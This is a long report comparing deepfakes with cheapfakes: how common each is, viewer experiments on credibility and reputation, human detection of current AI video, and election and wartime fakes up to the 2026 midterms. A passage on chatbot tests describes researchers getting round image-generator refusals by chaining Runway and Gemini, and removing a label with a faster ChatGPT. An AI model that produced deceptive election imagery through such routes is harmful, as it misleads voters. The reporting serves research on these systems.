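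Still, many deepfakes would have to go unnoticed for them to outnumber cheapfakes. CONVEX contains about five cheapfakes for every AI-generated image. Even if note-writers caught every cheapfake, the two kinds would be equally common only if about four AI images went unnoticed for each one caught. Note-writers also miss cheapfakes, because a real photograph with a false caption gives readers little reason to doubt it. Cheapfakes would therefore have to be about five times as likely to be noticed as deepfakes for the two to be equally common. That is a big difference, though it might not be absurd for the best AI images of 2026. For video, over the whole period that CONVEX covers, cheapfakes would have to be six to seven times as likely to be noticed.

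Chrysidis and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the most active 10% of contributors write about 58% of all Community Notes. If some of them focus on exposing AI pictures, AI's share of the notes goes up. Fact-checkers also have limited time, and they choose claims that are popular, harmful or possible to disprove. They might favour miscaptioned media because they can debunk an old clip quickly and conclusively when the original can be found, but they might also favour deepfakes because AI has been in the news for years. Dufour and colleagues presume that fact-checkers' choices reflect the real mix "to a meaningful degree". That is reasonable for a gap as wide as the one they found in 2022, but less so for small differences such as the one between AI and edited video.

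CONVEX does not include fakes that people deleted before the researchers could collect them, and it is unclear whether this affects cheapfakes or deepfakes more. Both main sources also cover mostly public posts. Few fact-checkers can see what people share in family chats on WhatsApp, where a forwarded clip often arrives without its original caption or any correction.

The largest gap is in fakes that were never meant for the public. Someone who receives a phone call in a cloned voice usually has no recording to send to a fact-checker and is more likely to call the bank. A woman whose classmates pass around a fabricated nude of her doesn't need an article establishing that it is false, and publicity could make things worse. Researchers have to count sexual images and fraud from other sources, such as police reports, surveys of victims or searches of the websites involved. The figures above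 don't rule out that deepfakes are a small minority of political fakes but a large majority of some of these other kinds.

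## Whether people believe deepfakes more than cheapfakes

A fake can seem credible to viewers, leave them with a false belief, or make them think worse of the person shown, and in experiments it often does one of these without the others. There is no good evidence that viewers find deepfakes more credible than cheapfakes, and in the most direct comparisons they found deepfakes less credible. But both kinds can leave false beliefs in viewers who doubt what they see, and deepfakes can also damage a person's reputation among those viewers. Most of these experiments used deepfakes much cruder than those of 2026.

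### One false claim, three techniques

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, tested three techniques with the same politician and the same false claim. In April and May 2023 they showed 802 Austrian adults a Facebook post containing a short video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Each participant saw one of four versions:

- **Genuine:** an extract from a 2021 interview in which she stressed the importance of Christian values in Europe, with an accurate caption.
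- **Miscaptioned:** the same extract, with a caption claiming that she "openly admits that only Christian refugees from Ukraine are welcome".
- **Edited:** the false caption, and a video with audio from her other interviews spliced in, so that she seemed to welcome Christian refugees in particular.
- **Deepfake:** the false caption, and a new sentence making the claim outright. A human voice imitator recorded the sentence, and the phone app Reface changed von der Leyen's lips to match.

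The researchers call only the edited version a cheapfake, but the miscaptioned one is too, in the broad sense used here. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. To measure credibility, the researchers asked them how authentic and factually correct the post was. To measure false belief, they asked how accurate the statement was that von der Leyen favours giving preference to Christian refugees. To measure participants' view of her, they combined ratings of fairness, honesty, friendliness and corruption.

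| Average score, 1 to 7 | Genuine | Miscaptioned | Edited | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the post | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |
| False belief about her | 3.47 | 3.87 | 4.25 | 4.01 |
| View of her integrity | 4.06 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 3.54 |

The paper reports the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals for all three comparisons imply 2.73, so the last two digits were probably swapped.

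The deepfake was less credible than each of the other versions. The paper measures differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individual answers vary. The deepfake scored 1.05 points below the genuine video, and the standard deviation was about 1.65, so d was roughly 0.6, a medium effect by the usual convention. The gap was smaller between the deepfake and the miscaptioned video (0.39) and between the deepfake and the edited video (0.32). The miscaptioned video scored a little below the genuine one, but that difference could be due to chance.

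The results for false belief were different. Compared with the genuine video, both the edited video (d = 0.44) and the deepfake (d = 0.30) made people more likely to accept the false statement. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a d of 0.44 means that a randomly chosen viewer of the edited video would score higher on false belief than a randomly chosen viewer of the genuine one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The edited video had a slightly larger effect than the deepfake, but the difference could be due to chance. The miscaptioned video had no significant effect on belief, although with about 200 people in each group the study could easily have missed a small one.

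These changes are modest. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average the fakes moved people from mild disagreement to being roughly undecided. The fakes showed no effect on belief in three other false statements, about church and politics in the EU and its treatment of refugees. The statement that did show an effect was close to what the post had said, so some participants may have been repeating the post's message rather than giving their own belief. Weikmann and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and tried to reduce the problem by placing the question late in the survey among other statements.

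Only the deepfake significantly worsened people's view of von der Leyen compared with the genuine video (d = 0.30). The difference between the deepfake and the cheapfake, an edited video, was only 0.21 points and not significant. The study is therefore good evidence that this deepfake harmed her reputation, but only weakly supports the claim that it did more harm than the cheapfake.

Weikmann and colleagues also tested whether credibility accounted for the false beliefs, and found no sign that it did. They suggest that seeing and hearing someone say the words may leave a memory that overrides the viewer's doubts. They measured everything in one sitting, so they couldn't test how the memory and the doubts change over time.

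The comparison put the deepfake at a slight disadvantage, because the edited video used von der Leyen's real voice while the deepfake used an imitator's. Some of the deepfake's low credibility may have come from the imitation, which involved no AI. A good voice clone might have been more believable.

### Comparisons with other fakes and with text

Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, also found deepfakes less credible than cheapfakes, this time with an anti-immigration message. He tested the two in separate experiments, so the comparison is less direct than in the Austrian study. Neither was more credible than the same disinformation in writing.

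*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026), a more recent experiment with 982 Americans, compared the credibility of text, AI-generated still images and real videos taken out of context. On the disappearance of flight MH370, the three forms were about equally credible. On the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the out-of-context videos were more credible than either the text or the AI images. This is some evidence that people believe cheapfakes more, but because the AI images were stills, the videos may have been more credible because they were videos, not because the footage was authentic.

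Cheapfakes aren't always more credible than text either. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports experiments with 874 and 733 people on visual material taken out of context. Cheapfakes made by editing video were no more credible than false text or false still images, but cheapfakes could mislead people when other users endorsed them. Most experiments show posts without these endorsements, so they may underestimate how persuasive an ordinary false caption is on social media.

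The largest comparison with text is *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025). They made new deepfakes with a professional actor and industry partners. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the study involved 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, as a deepfake video, as audio, as text or as a skit by an impersonator.

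The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the fake audio 44% and the fake text 42%, and the differences were not significant. Four in ten is a large share, but a faker could apparently have deceived as many people with a written headline. The deepfake also did not make people feel significantly worse about Warren than the fake audio, the fake text or an ordinary attack advertisement did.

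Dan's experiment, in which cheap and deep fake videos both damaged a politician's reputation, seems to contradict this. Text-only fakes about the same kinds of scandal (sex, corruption and prejudice) did no such damage. The two studies' results may differ because Dan's politician was fictitious, so the video was nearly all that viewers had to go on. Most of the Americans in the other study presumably already had an opinion of Warren, and a single video may not add much to that.

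Video may also be more memorable than text. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing deepfakes he could of two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, in false but plausible scandals. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered the scandal after reading about it, compared with 14% after hearing or watching an ordinary deepfake and 25% after a better one made with a paid service.

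The effect on votes was less consistent. Some of the fakes made people less willing to vote for Harris, but those of McDonald had no such effect. The study had only 443 participants and one invented story per politician, so the difference could have come from the politicians, the stories or chance. Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. The rise from 14% to 25% still suggests that quality matters, and ordinary users can now make much better fakes.

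### Harm that survives disbelief

Some deepfakes damage a politician even when few viewers believe them. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, surveyed people three times in the United States and the Netherlands. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, the researchers recruited more than 3,000 adults in 2021 and showed them either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants.

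In both countries, participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician, partly because opponents' ratings were already very low. Americans who saw the video twice thought even worse of Pelosi, although they found it no more believable. The deepfakes did not change opinions on the subject of the speech, so Americans did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

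Reading a fact-check straight after the video made participants believe it even less, but did not repair the politician's reputation. A media literacy warning before the video had almost no effect. Dan was more optimistic about journalists' fact-checks, which reduced the harm in her experiment, though a correction can reduce harm without removing it. In the Pelosi and Buma study, most of the damage faded within about a week anyway.

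This study did not include a cheapfake, so it can't show that only deepfakes do harm even when people don't believe them. The Austrian experiment suggests that cheapfakes can too, at least when the harm is a false belief, since the edited video also misled people who, on average, rated its credibility below the midpoint.

Even telling people that a particular video is fake doesn't fully protect them from its influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. For each confession, they filmed a real version with an actor and made a deepfake from the same script. They also made a control version of the official's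 confession, in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

Some participants first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table shows the percentage who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
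| Official, real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real video | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

Only 10.4% of those who saw the control version of the official's video gave such an answer. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Some people may not have believed the warning, so the researchers also looked at just the participants who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake. Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of this group still relied on the video to judge the person guilty.

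The groups were small, with 34 to 60 people in each cell of the table, but the pattern was similar every time. The larger problem is that everything was fictional. A participant who knows that John Carter is an invented character might treat his confession as a clue to the story, even with a warning attached. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out such explanations. With a real official, people would have more reason to ask who made the fake and why.

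Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in an experiment with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician of being the driver. A specific warning clearly reduced their belief in his guilt, but people who received the warning still believed in his guilt more than people who had seen no video. The larger sample makes the result more precise, but this case was also fictional, so the main objection still applies.

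General warnings can also affect how people judge real videos. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning lowered ratings of guilt after the real confession as well as the fake one, but it didn't make people more likely to say that the video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they may make people cynical about genuine recordings. Barari and colleagues found that giving people information or reminding them about accuracy helped only sometimes, and only a little.

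### Telling current AI video from real video

Deepfakes had low credibility in these experiments partly because of visible and audible flaws, which have since become harder to find. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on clips of a single person speaking, made with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They mixed these with real clips and with fakes from two collections of mostly older kinds, such as face swaps and lip-sync. An estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities, labelled 30 silent five-second clips per session as real or fake.

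| Source of the clips | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current generators (DF26) | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 71.3% |

The students called 52.6% of the AI clips in DF26 fake, but only 24% of the real ones. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would have called both kinds fake at about the same rate, so they could often see something wrong. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as barely above chance, which understates how well they did. The students were still clearly worse at recognising current fakes than older ones.

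The results varied a lot by generator. Participants recognised 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 as AI-generated, but only 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. The hardest to recognise were clips that a version of LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download, had generated from the first frame of a real video. Participants labelled 25.2% of these as AI-generated, about the same share as they would have mislabelled if the clips had been genuine. Each figure rests on only 100 to 130 answers, so it could be off by eight or nine points, but the gap between the highest and lowest figures is much larger than that.

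Leaving out the sound probably made the task harder. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) tested people on real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Accuracy was 57% with a transcript, 64% with silent video and 86% with video and sound. People relied more on how the politicians spoke than on what they said. But sound helped less when the speech was synthetic. In a later experiment in the same paper, participants recognised 83% of deepfakes voiced by an actor but only 72% of those with synthetic speech, and voice clones have improved since then.

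Some older deepfakes were also hard to spot. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which only 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The drop in DF26 is more informative than comparing separate studies because the same people judged old and new fakes under the same conditions.

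People find AI-generated photographs harder to detect than AI-generated videos. Participants in the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) could not identify AI-generated faces in photographs, but they did better than software on videos. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2025), a survey of 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China, found accuracy below 50% for images and slightly higher for audio. People seem to underestimate this difficulty. According to The Nation (2026), most Americans in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident that they could identify AI images and videos.

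Cheapfakes are still hard to spot. In the earlier experiment, people without a search engine correctly judged whether captions matched their pictures about 65% of the time. The students in DF26 averaged 64%. The tasks are too different for the similar scores to mean much, but unaided viewers seem to be poor at both.

### How far the experiments apply to current fakes

The Warren deepfake dates from 2020, the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes from 2021, and the von der Leyen deepfake from 2023. Their makers used voice actors or imitators, and the Pelosi and Buma videos had minor visual glitches. The finding that deepfakes are less credible than cheapfakes may therefore be out of date. The finding that deepfakes can harm people who don't believe them is probably more likely to still hold, since better quality is unlikely to make deepfakes less harmful.

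However, better quality can at most make a deepfake look and sound like a genuine recording, which miscaptioned footage already is. A deepfake also gives its maker control over the content. The genuine von der Leyen interview did not contain the false claim, so the caption had to supply it, whereas the deepfake showed her making the claim. If a current model could produce that deepfake without the flaws, it might be as credible as the miscaptioned video and more misleading. Repeating the Austrian experiment with a 2026 voice clone and video model would test this directly.

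Many of the messages were also implausible, such as Pelosi supporting the Capitol rioters, so viewers had reason to doubt them before looking at the picture. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked people to sort real news clips from deepfakes. Washington University in St. Louis reports that 89% correctly identified a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% identified one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about a tax plan. A fake is more likely to be believed if its claim is unremarkable, but such a claim also does less damage.

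Politics affected judgements of genuine clips too. In one real recording, Barack Obama apparently hinted at a post-election deal with Russia's president. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. People who judge a clip partly by whether it suits their side may make similar mistakes with cheapfakes and deepfakes, however good the picture is.

Most participants saw a fake once, in a survey they were paid to complete attentively. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded people who couldn't answer a question about the video. Many would have scrolled past it on a phone, which would make real effects smaller than those in the experiments, but repetition and endorsement by friends could make them larger. Because researchers usually tell participants the truth at the end, they can't track an uncorrected false belief for months.

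Nearly all the experiments on belief and reputation took place in the United States or western Europe. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, notes that little research covers public reactions to deepfakes in fragile states, where trust in institutions is low and propaganda is intense. A fact-check from a national broadcaster might reduce belief in a fake in Austria but have very little effect in a country where most people distrust the broadcaster. It is unclear whether such distrust would increase belief in cheapfakes or deepfakes more.

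## Political and wartime disinformation

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk, partly because of AI. Later that year the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They concluded in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that political misinformation is not an AI problem.

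The argument that generative AI adds little to political disinformation has three premises: in half of the cases studied, nobody was trying to deceive voters; people could have made the deceptive fakes cheaply without AI; and the main limit on misinformation is demand rather than supply. The argument was a fair reading of 2024, but the premise about cost is weak for imitated voices, and the premise about demand is weak where voters know little about the candidates.

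### Whether the election deepfakes were deceptive

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the 78 cases by apparent intent and classed 39 as deceptive and 39 as non-deceptive. Deceptive cases included those in which someone had made a candidate seem to say something he or she never said. Parodies, chatbot errors and campaigns' open use of AI counted as non-deceptive. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they apparently just wanted to improve their material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages at meet-and-greets, and a clone of his voice read them out.

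Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses. Without them, 35 of the remaining 74 cases were deceptive, or 47%.

The database contains only cases that journalists noticed, and a campaign's open use of AI is much easier to notice than a successful deception. The true share of deceptive cases could therefore be well above half. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the total may be small either because deepfakes were rare or because many are missing. A fake made without intent to deceive can also mislead people later, as when Musk reposted the Harris parody without its label.

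The German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American think tank, provides a longer list in *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, which covers 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. GMF judged that 39% of the elections held since autumn 2023 had featured a significant deepfake campaign. But it also found that many of the fakes, especially the images, were not necessarily believable, and that AI was used as much for artistic promotion as for deceit. GMF's findings on intent therefore mostly agree with Kapoor and Narayanan's. Its list is a bigger problem for their claim about cost, because most of the fakes on it include synthetic sound.

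### What the fakes would have cost without AI

For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would cost to hire a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to make something similar. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-generated actually featured a hired stage actor.

Other fakers that year did not use AI. Actors appeared in a video that falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. In India, someone edited a recording of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win, cutting out the word "not". The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found seven times as many cheapfakes as AI-generated fakes in the misinformation it documented about the US election. At one Indian fact-checker, the ratio was about ten to one if traditional edits are included, and in Bangladesh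 it was over 20 to one.

The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it played a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it about as easily. Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the recording, told NBC News that cloning the voice took him under 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, paid him $150. If an impersonator had charged $300, AI would have saved Kramer $150. The US Federal Communications Commission later fined Kramer $6 million.

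However, an estimate in dollars leaves out the risk that a hired person will reveal who hired them. Carpenter told journalists that Kramer had paid him. Kramer could have made the recording himself with a commercial voice-cloning website, without an accomplice who could expose him.

Hiring an impersonator also depends on finding a good one, which is harder for a state legislator than for Biden. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. A forger using ordinary editing could only have rearranged words that Šimečka had already been recorded saying. The alternative was to find a mimic who could imitate Šimečka and could be trusted to keep quiet. The recording came out during the legal pause in campaigning before the vote, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's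 party came second, but it is unclear whether the recording affected the result.

AI-generated audio appears in 69% of GMF's cases, video in 55% and images in 20%, while 44% combine several types, chiefly audio and video. The first three figures add up to 144%, as they would if 44% of the cases contained two types and the rest only one. If all of those combined cases paired audio with video, then 25% of the total (69 − 44), or about 33 fakes, consisted of a voice alone, and about 59 had both synthetic sound and synthetic video. Some of these voices may have been invented narrators rather than imitations of real people. Still, photo-editing skills would be little help with most of these cases.

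The cost difference between manual editing and AI also matters more when someone wants many versions of a fake. At $300 each, a hundred manually edited versions would cost $30,000 and take an editor weeks, while a hundred 15-second clips from a current video model cost about $105. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably argue that making misinformation was never the expensive part. Someone still has to get it in front of voters, and they don't think generative AI makes that cheaper.

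*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case from October 2026, an Iranian operation that OpenAI had stopped. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their copy, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Legitimate outlets published some of this work, which let the operatives reach those outlets' readers. The stories were text, but an invented journalist could presumably submit a fake photograph as well.

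### Whether demand sets the limit

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, people look for information that fits their worldview and are less sceptical when they find it. Successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it. This would explain why old footage and even video-game clips work despite their poor quality. It would also mean that a flood of deepfakes competes for the same partisans' attention without converting anyone else.

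Earlier failed predictions support Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, partly because it feared misinformation, and commentators raised the same alarm in 2023 when Meta released LLaMA, a far more powerful model that anyone could soon run. Kapoor and Narayanan found no large-scale persuasion of voters with either model. They say their argument applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties can reach voters about equally well.

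An election fake can work without fitting the voter's views. The New Hampshire robocall targeted Democrats, who had no particular wish to be told to stay at home but might have trusted the message because they trusted Biden. A false notice about the date of the vote or the location of a polling station doesn't depend on the voter's views either, since hardly anyone has a partisan preference about such details.

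Local races pose another difficulty because most voters have no firm opinion of, for example, a county board candidate, and so have less reason to reject a scandal about her. Dan's experiment, in which fake videos damaged a fictitious politician, may be a better guide to such races than the experiment about Elizabeth Warren, whom many participants already knew. Few fact-checkers cover local races, and the local newspaper may have closed, so good counts of fakes in these races are scarce.

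Both kinds of fake would benefit from this lack of scrutiny, but a deepfake may be easier to make. There is little old footage of an obscure candidate to miscaption or splice, whereas one recorded council meeting easily contains the 10 to 30 seconds of speech that a voice clone needs.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote before AI became common in American political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists that tracks election ads, found that less than $50,000 was spent on AI-generated ads in 2024. It began a new count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated it in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures below are from its next release, as reported in Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

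| Count | AI advertisements | Spending on them | Average per advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | about $600,000 |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | about $490,000 |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | more than $137 million | about $620,000 |

After the election, Deck (2026) gave a final total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing an article from the journalism institute Poynter. Deck doesn't say who did the counting, but describes the sum as more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The $187 million is 3,740 times Wesleyan's $50,000, so it probably continues Wesleyan's series.

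According to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), spending on all advertising for the cycle had passed $7 billion by 29 October, so the known AI advertisements accounted for less than 3% of it. The true share is higher, because the researchers find AI advertisements through disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing, and they warn that they must be missing some.

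The dollar figures are estimates of what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, and they support Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution. A sponsor who spends $600,000 on airtime gains little by saving a few thousand on actors and a film crew. For that sponsor, the benefits of AI are speed and footage of an opponent who would never have agreed to appear.

Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the 220 advertisements and Democrats for 12%. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, attributes the gap to Republicans' more favourable view of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

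### Labelled attack advertisements and deception

The Wesleyan count includes any AI-generated or AI-enhanced advertisement, whether or not it was deceptive. For example, an advertisement could be counted because it used a synthetic handshake in place of a stock clip. Only 27% of the advertisements carried a disclaimer, but the lack of one does not show that the other 73% misled anyone about an important fact.

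Even a labelled AI advertisement can mislead viewers. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes a labelled party advertisement from the Texas Senate race between the Democrat James Talarico and the Republican Ken Paxton. In it, an AI-generated Talarico recited his real past posts. If viewers notice the label, they won't mistake the advertisement for real footage, and under a strict definition it isn't a deepfake. But although Talarico wrote the words, the AI-generated face and tone of voice can make an earnest post seem smug.

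The group Citizens for Sanity went further with a video in which a lifelike Talarico called Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurried three children past him. PolitiFact found that the events were not real. Some viewers probably took the video as broad mockery, but the joke depends on their believing that he holds such views.

In one of Paxton's own advertisements, an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered what Rogelberg calls a fabricated monologue on God and gender. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes the AI Talarico delivering some of his most controversial statements in what may be the same advertisement. The two reports could leave readers with opposite impressions of whether the speech was invented or quoted, which is the most important fact about an advertisement like this. Talarico said that his opponents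 were lying.

Sorting the 220 advertisements properly would require recording what each one claimed, whether the claim was true, and whether the advertisement carried a label. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments on warnings suggest that even a clear label does not prevent all of the harm.

Voters appear to object to both the deception and the technology, but more to the deception. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, reported by Greenwood, 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. 84% also objected to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice.

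### What chatbots would produce

People without an advertising budget could also make election fakes in 2026. Ahmed describes tests of popular chatbots that researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August. The researchers gave six chatbots written false claims about rigged voting machines or voting by noncitizens, and none endorsed them, even under pressure.

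Every tool produced some kind of convincing false image. The researchers obtained an image of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a forged government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and a picture of an invented raid on people registering voters. When shown the fakes and asked whether they were authentic, most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

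Some of the refusals were easy to get around. When the researchers asked the image generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters. They then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots. One version of ChatGPT offered to label the fake memo as fictional and would not remove the label, but a faster version removed it on request.

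In October the researchers repeated the image tests. ChatGPT now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, and its slower version refused to make the memo. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark. Meta AI, which had refused in April to produce a fake executive order on mail voting, now produced one with some garbled text.

These tests are good evidence about supply, but they don't measure how many people made such pictures or who believed them. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly answer that anybody with a word processor can fake a memo. That answer applies less well to the ballot-box picture, because making it without AI takes a drop box, a stack of ballots and an accomplice, or some skill at pasting images together.

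### After the vote

Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, concluded that AI did not define the 2024 campaign. The early assessment of 2026 is similar, despite the money involved. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that Talarico won his race although he was among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

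Talarico's victory is weak evidence about the effect of the advertisements, since he might have won by more without them. Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot and also paid for most of the AI advertisements, so a general swing against the party could hide either a small effect in its favour or a backlash. Testing this would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements. The result does show that a wave of deepfakes does not reliably defeat a candidate.

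Future campaigns may use AI differently. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that AI companies gathered data during the midterms that will help them aim advertisements at very specific audiences. If so, AI would make distribution more efficient, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan thought it left distribution unchanged.

### Recycled and generated footage in the Iran war

A war creates a sudden demand for pictures of particular events, often from places that journalists cannot reach. During the 2026 war with Iran, people met this demand with fakes made both with and without AI. AI-generated content was the leading form of false news in the shorter war of June 2025. EDMO's monthly figures for 2026 don't separate the war from other subjects, so they don't show whether this happened again, and a comparison of the two kinds of fake has to rely on individual cases.

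Old footage of the market fire in Ajman could pass for a fire in several different places because most viewers see only flames, smoke and a road. Such recycled footage is therefore most useful for claims about a type of event, such as a large fire in a city. The AI-generated picture of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire could support only a rumour about that ship. Generated imagery is most useful when a claim names a target that nobody has ever filmed in flames.

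Counting files rather than false stories would make AI-generated fakes look more important in this war. One recycled clip can support several false stories, while a faker with an image generator can illustrate one rumour with ten pictures.

Real events nearby make recycled footage more believable, as the drone strike near Dubai's airport did for the Ajman clip. A generated video can also exploit a real attack, as the one of Evin Prison did in 2025, and the faker doesn't have to find a matching clip.

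The Trump White House released scores of AI-generated videos and gaming-inspired memes, some of which hyped up the war, according to The Express Tribune. Viewers are unlikely to mistake a video-game-style meme for combat footage, so the memes are propaganda more than deception. The newspaper also reported that Trump accused Iran of using AI to spread disinformation. Even if such an accusation is true of some images, it can help a government dismiss genuine ones.

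### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd at a rally by Detroit's airport. Journalists could easily disprove the claim because thousands of people had attended and many cameras had filmed them. Such a claim is harder to disprove when the only evidence is one recording from one phone.

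*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories about themselves as misinformation. Participants learned of a real politician's insensitive or embarrassing statement through text or a recording, and most then read a response attributed to the politician. In some responses, the politician said that misinformation was everywhere and nobody could know what to believe. In others, he accused his opponents of smearing him.

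When the evidence against them was text, politicians who falsely called it misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or did not respond. The results were weaker for video. Stressing general uncertainty worked no better than silence, and only some evidence suggested that blaming opponents helped.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that video had become easier to deny. They also noted that participants in earlier research had found half of the videos somewhat familiar, which may have made the denials less believable. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician, either the Republican Dade Phelan or the Democrat Robin Comey, slurring their words. All participants learned of the allegation that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement calling the video a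 deepfake, and half read an apology.

| Average score, 1 to 7 | Phelan: deepfake claim | Phelan: apology | Comey: deepfake claim | Comey: apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

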